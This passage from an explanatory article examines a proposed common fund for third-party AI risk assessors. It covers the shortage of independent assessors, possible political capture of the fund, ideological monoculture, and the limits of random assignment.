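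Finding 24 people with the right skills would be much harder, because many people who have them work for the companies or used to. Kalkar and colleagues cite research from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, that found "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and company staff and warned of a "monoculture" in how both groups think about risk. A common fund would change who pays these people, but not where they trained or who their friends are. If the fund also paid for training, as Kalkar and colleagues propose, it could enlarge the pool, but that would take years.

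If a law requires assessments before there are enough assessors, the assessments could be quick and superficial. An official might then trust a poor assessment more because it carried a state's approval. Illinois and California have left a year or more to prepare, and a government could also begin with one or two companies and a few narrow questions.

Whoever runs the fund could also use it to favour certain conclusions. A government that wants its AI industry to look safe could choose lenient assessors, and one in a dispute with a particular company could choose harsh ones. The White House's removal of Collin Burns from the American testing centre makes this a realistic worry. Kalkar and colleagues would allow a non-governmental body to approve assessors, as one already does for American engineering degrees. This would make assessors somewhat more independent of politicians, though lawmakers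 would still write the rules and could threaten to change them.

A single school of thought could also dominate the fund. Its managers might pay mainly for tests of extreme dangers if they all believed that AI would soon become very powerful, or neglect those tests if they all doubted it. Kalkar and colleagues want the fund to cover everyday harms, such as software that treats job applicants unfairly, as well as catastrophic ones. Two of them run a programme that tests AI in everyday use, so they could benefit from this choice, just as evaluators of catastrophic risks benefit from current priorities. Kalkar and colleagues admit that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify than financial ones and call for more research on them.

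Random assignment wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose five groups are qualified to check a claim that progress has sped up, and four of them already expect fast progress. If the fund picked two at random, the sceptical group would have only a 40% chance of being included. The administrator could instead pick one group of each kind, and require both to work from the same records and explain where they disagree.
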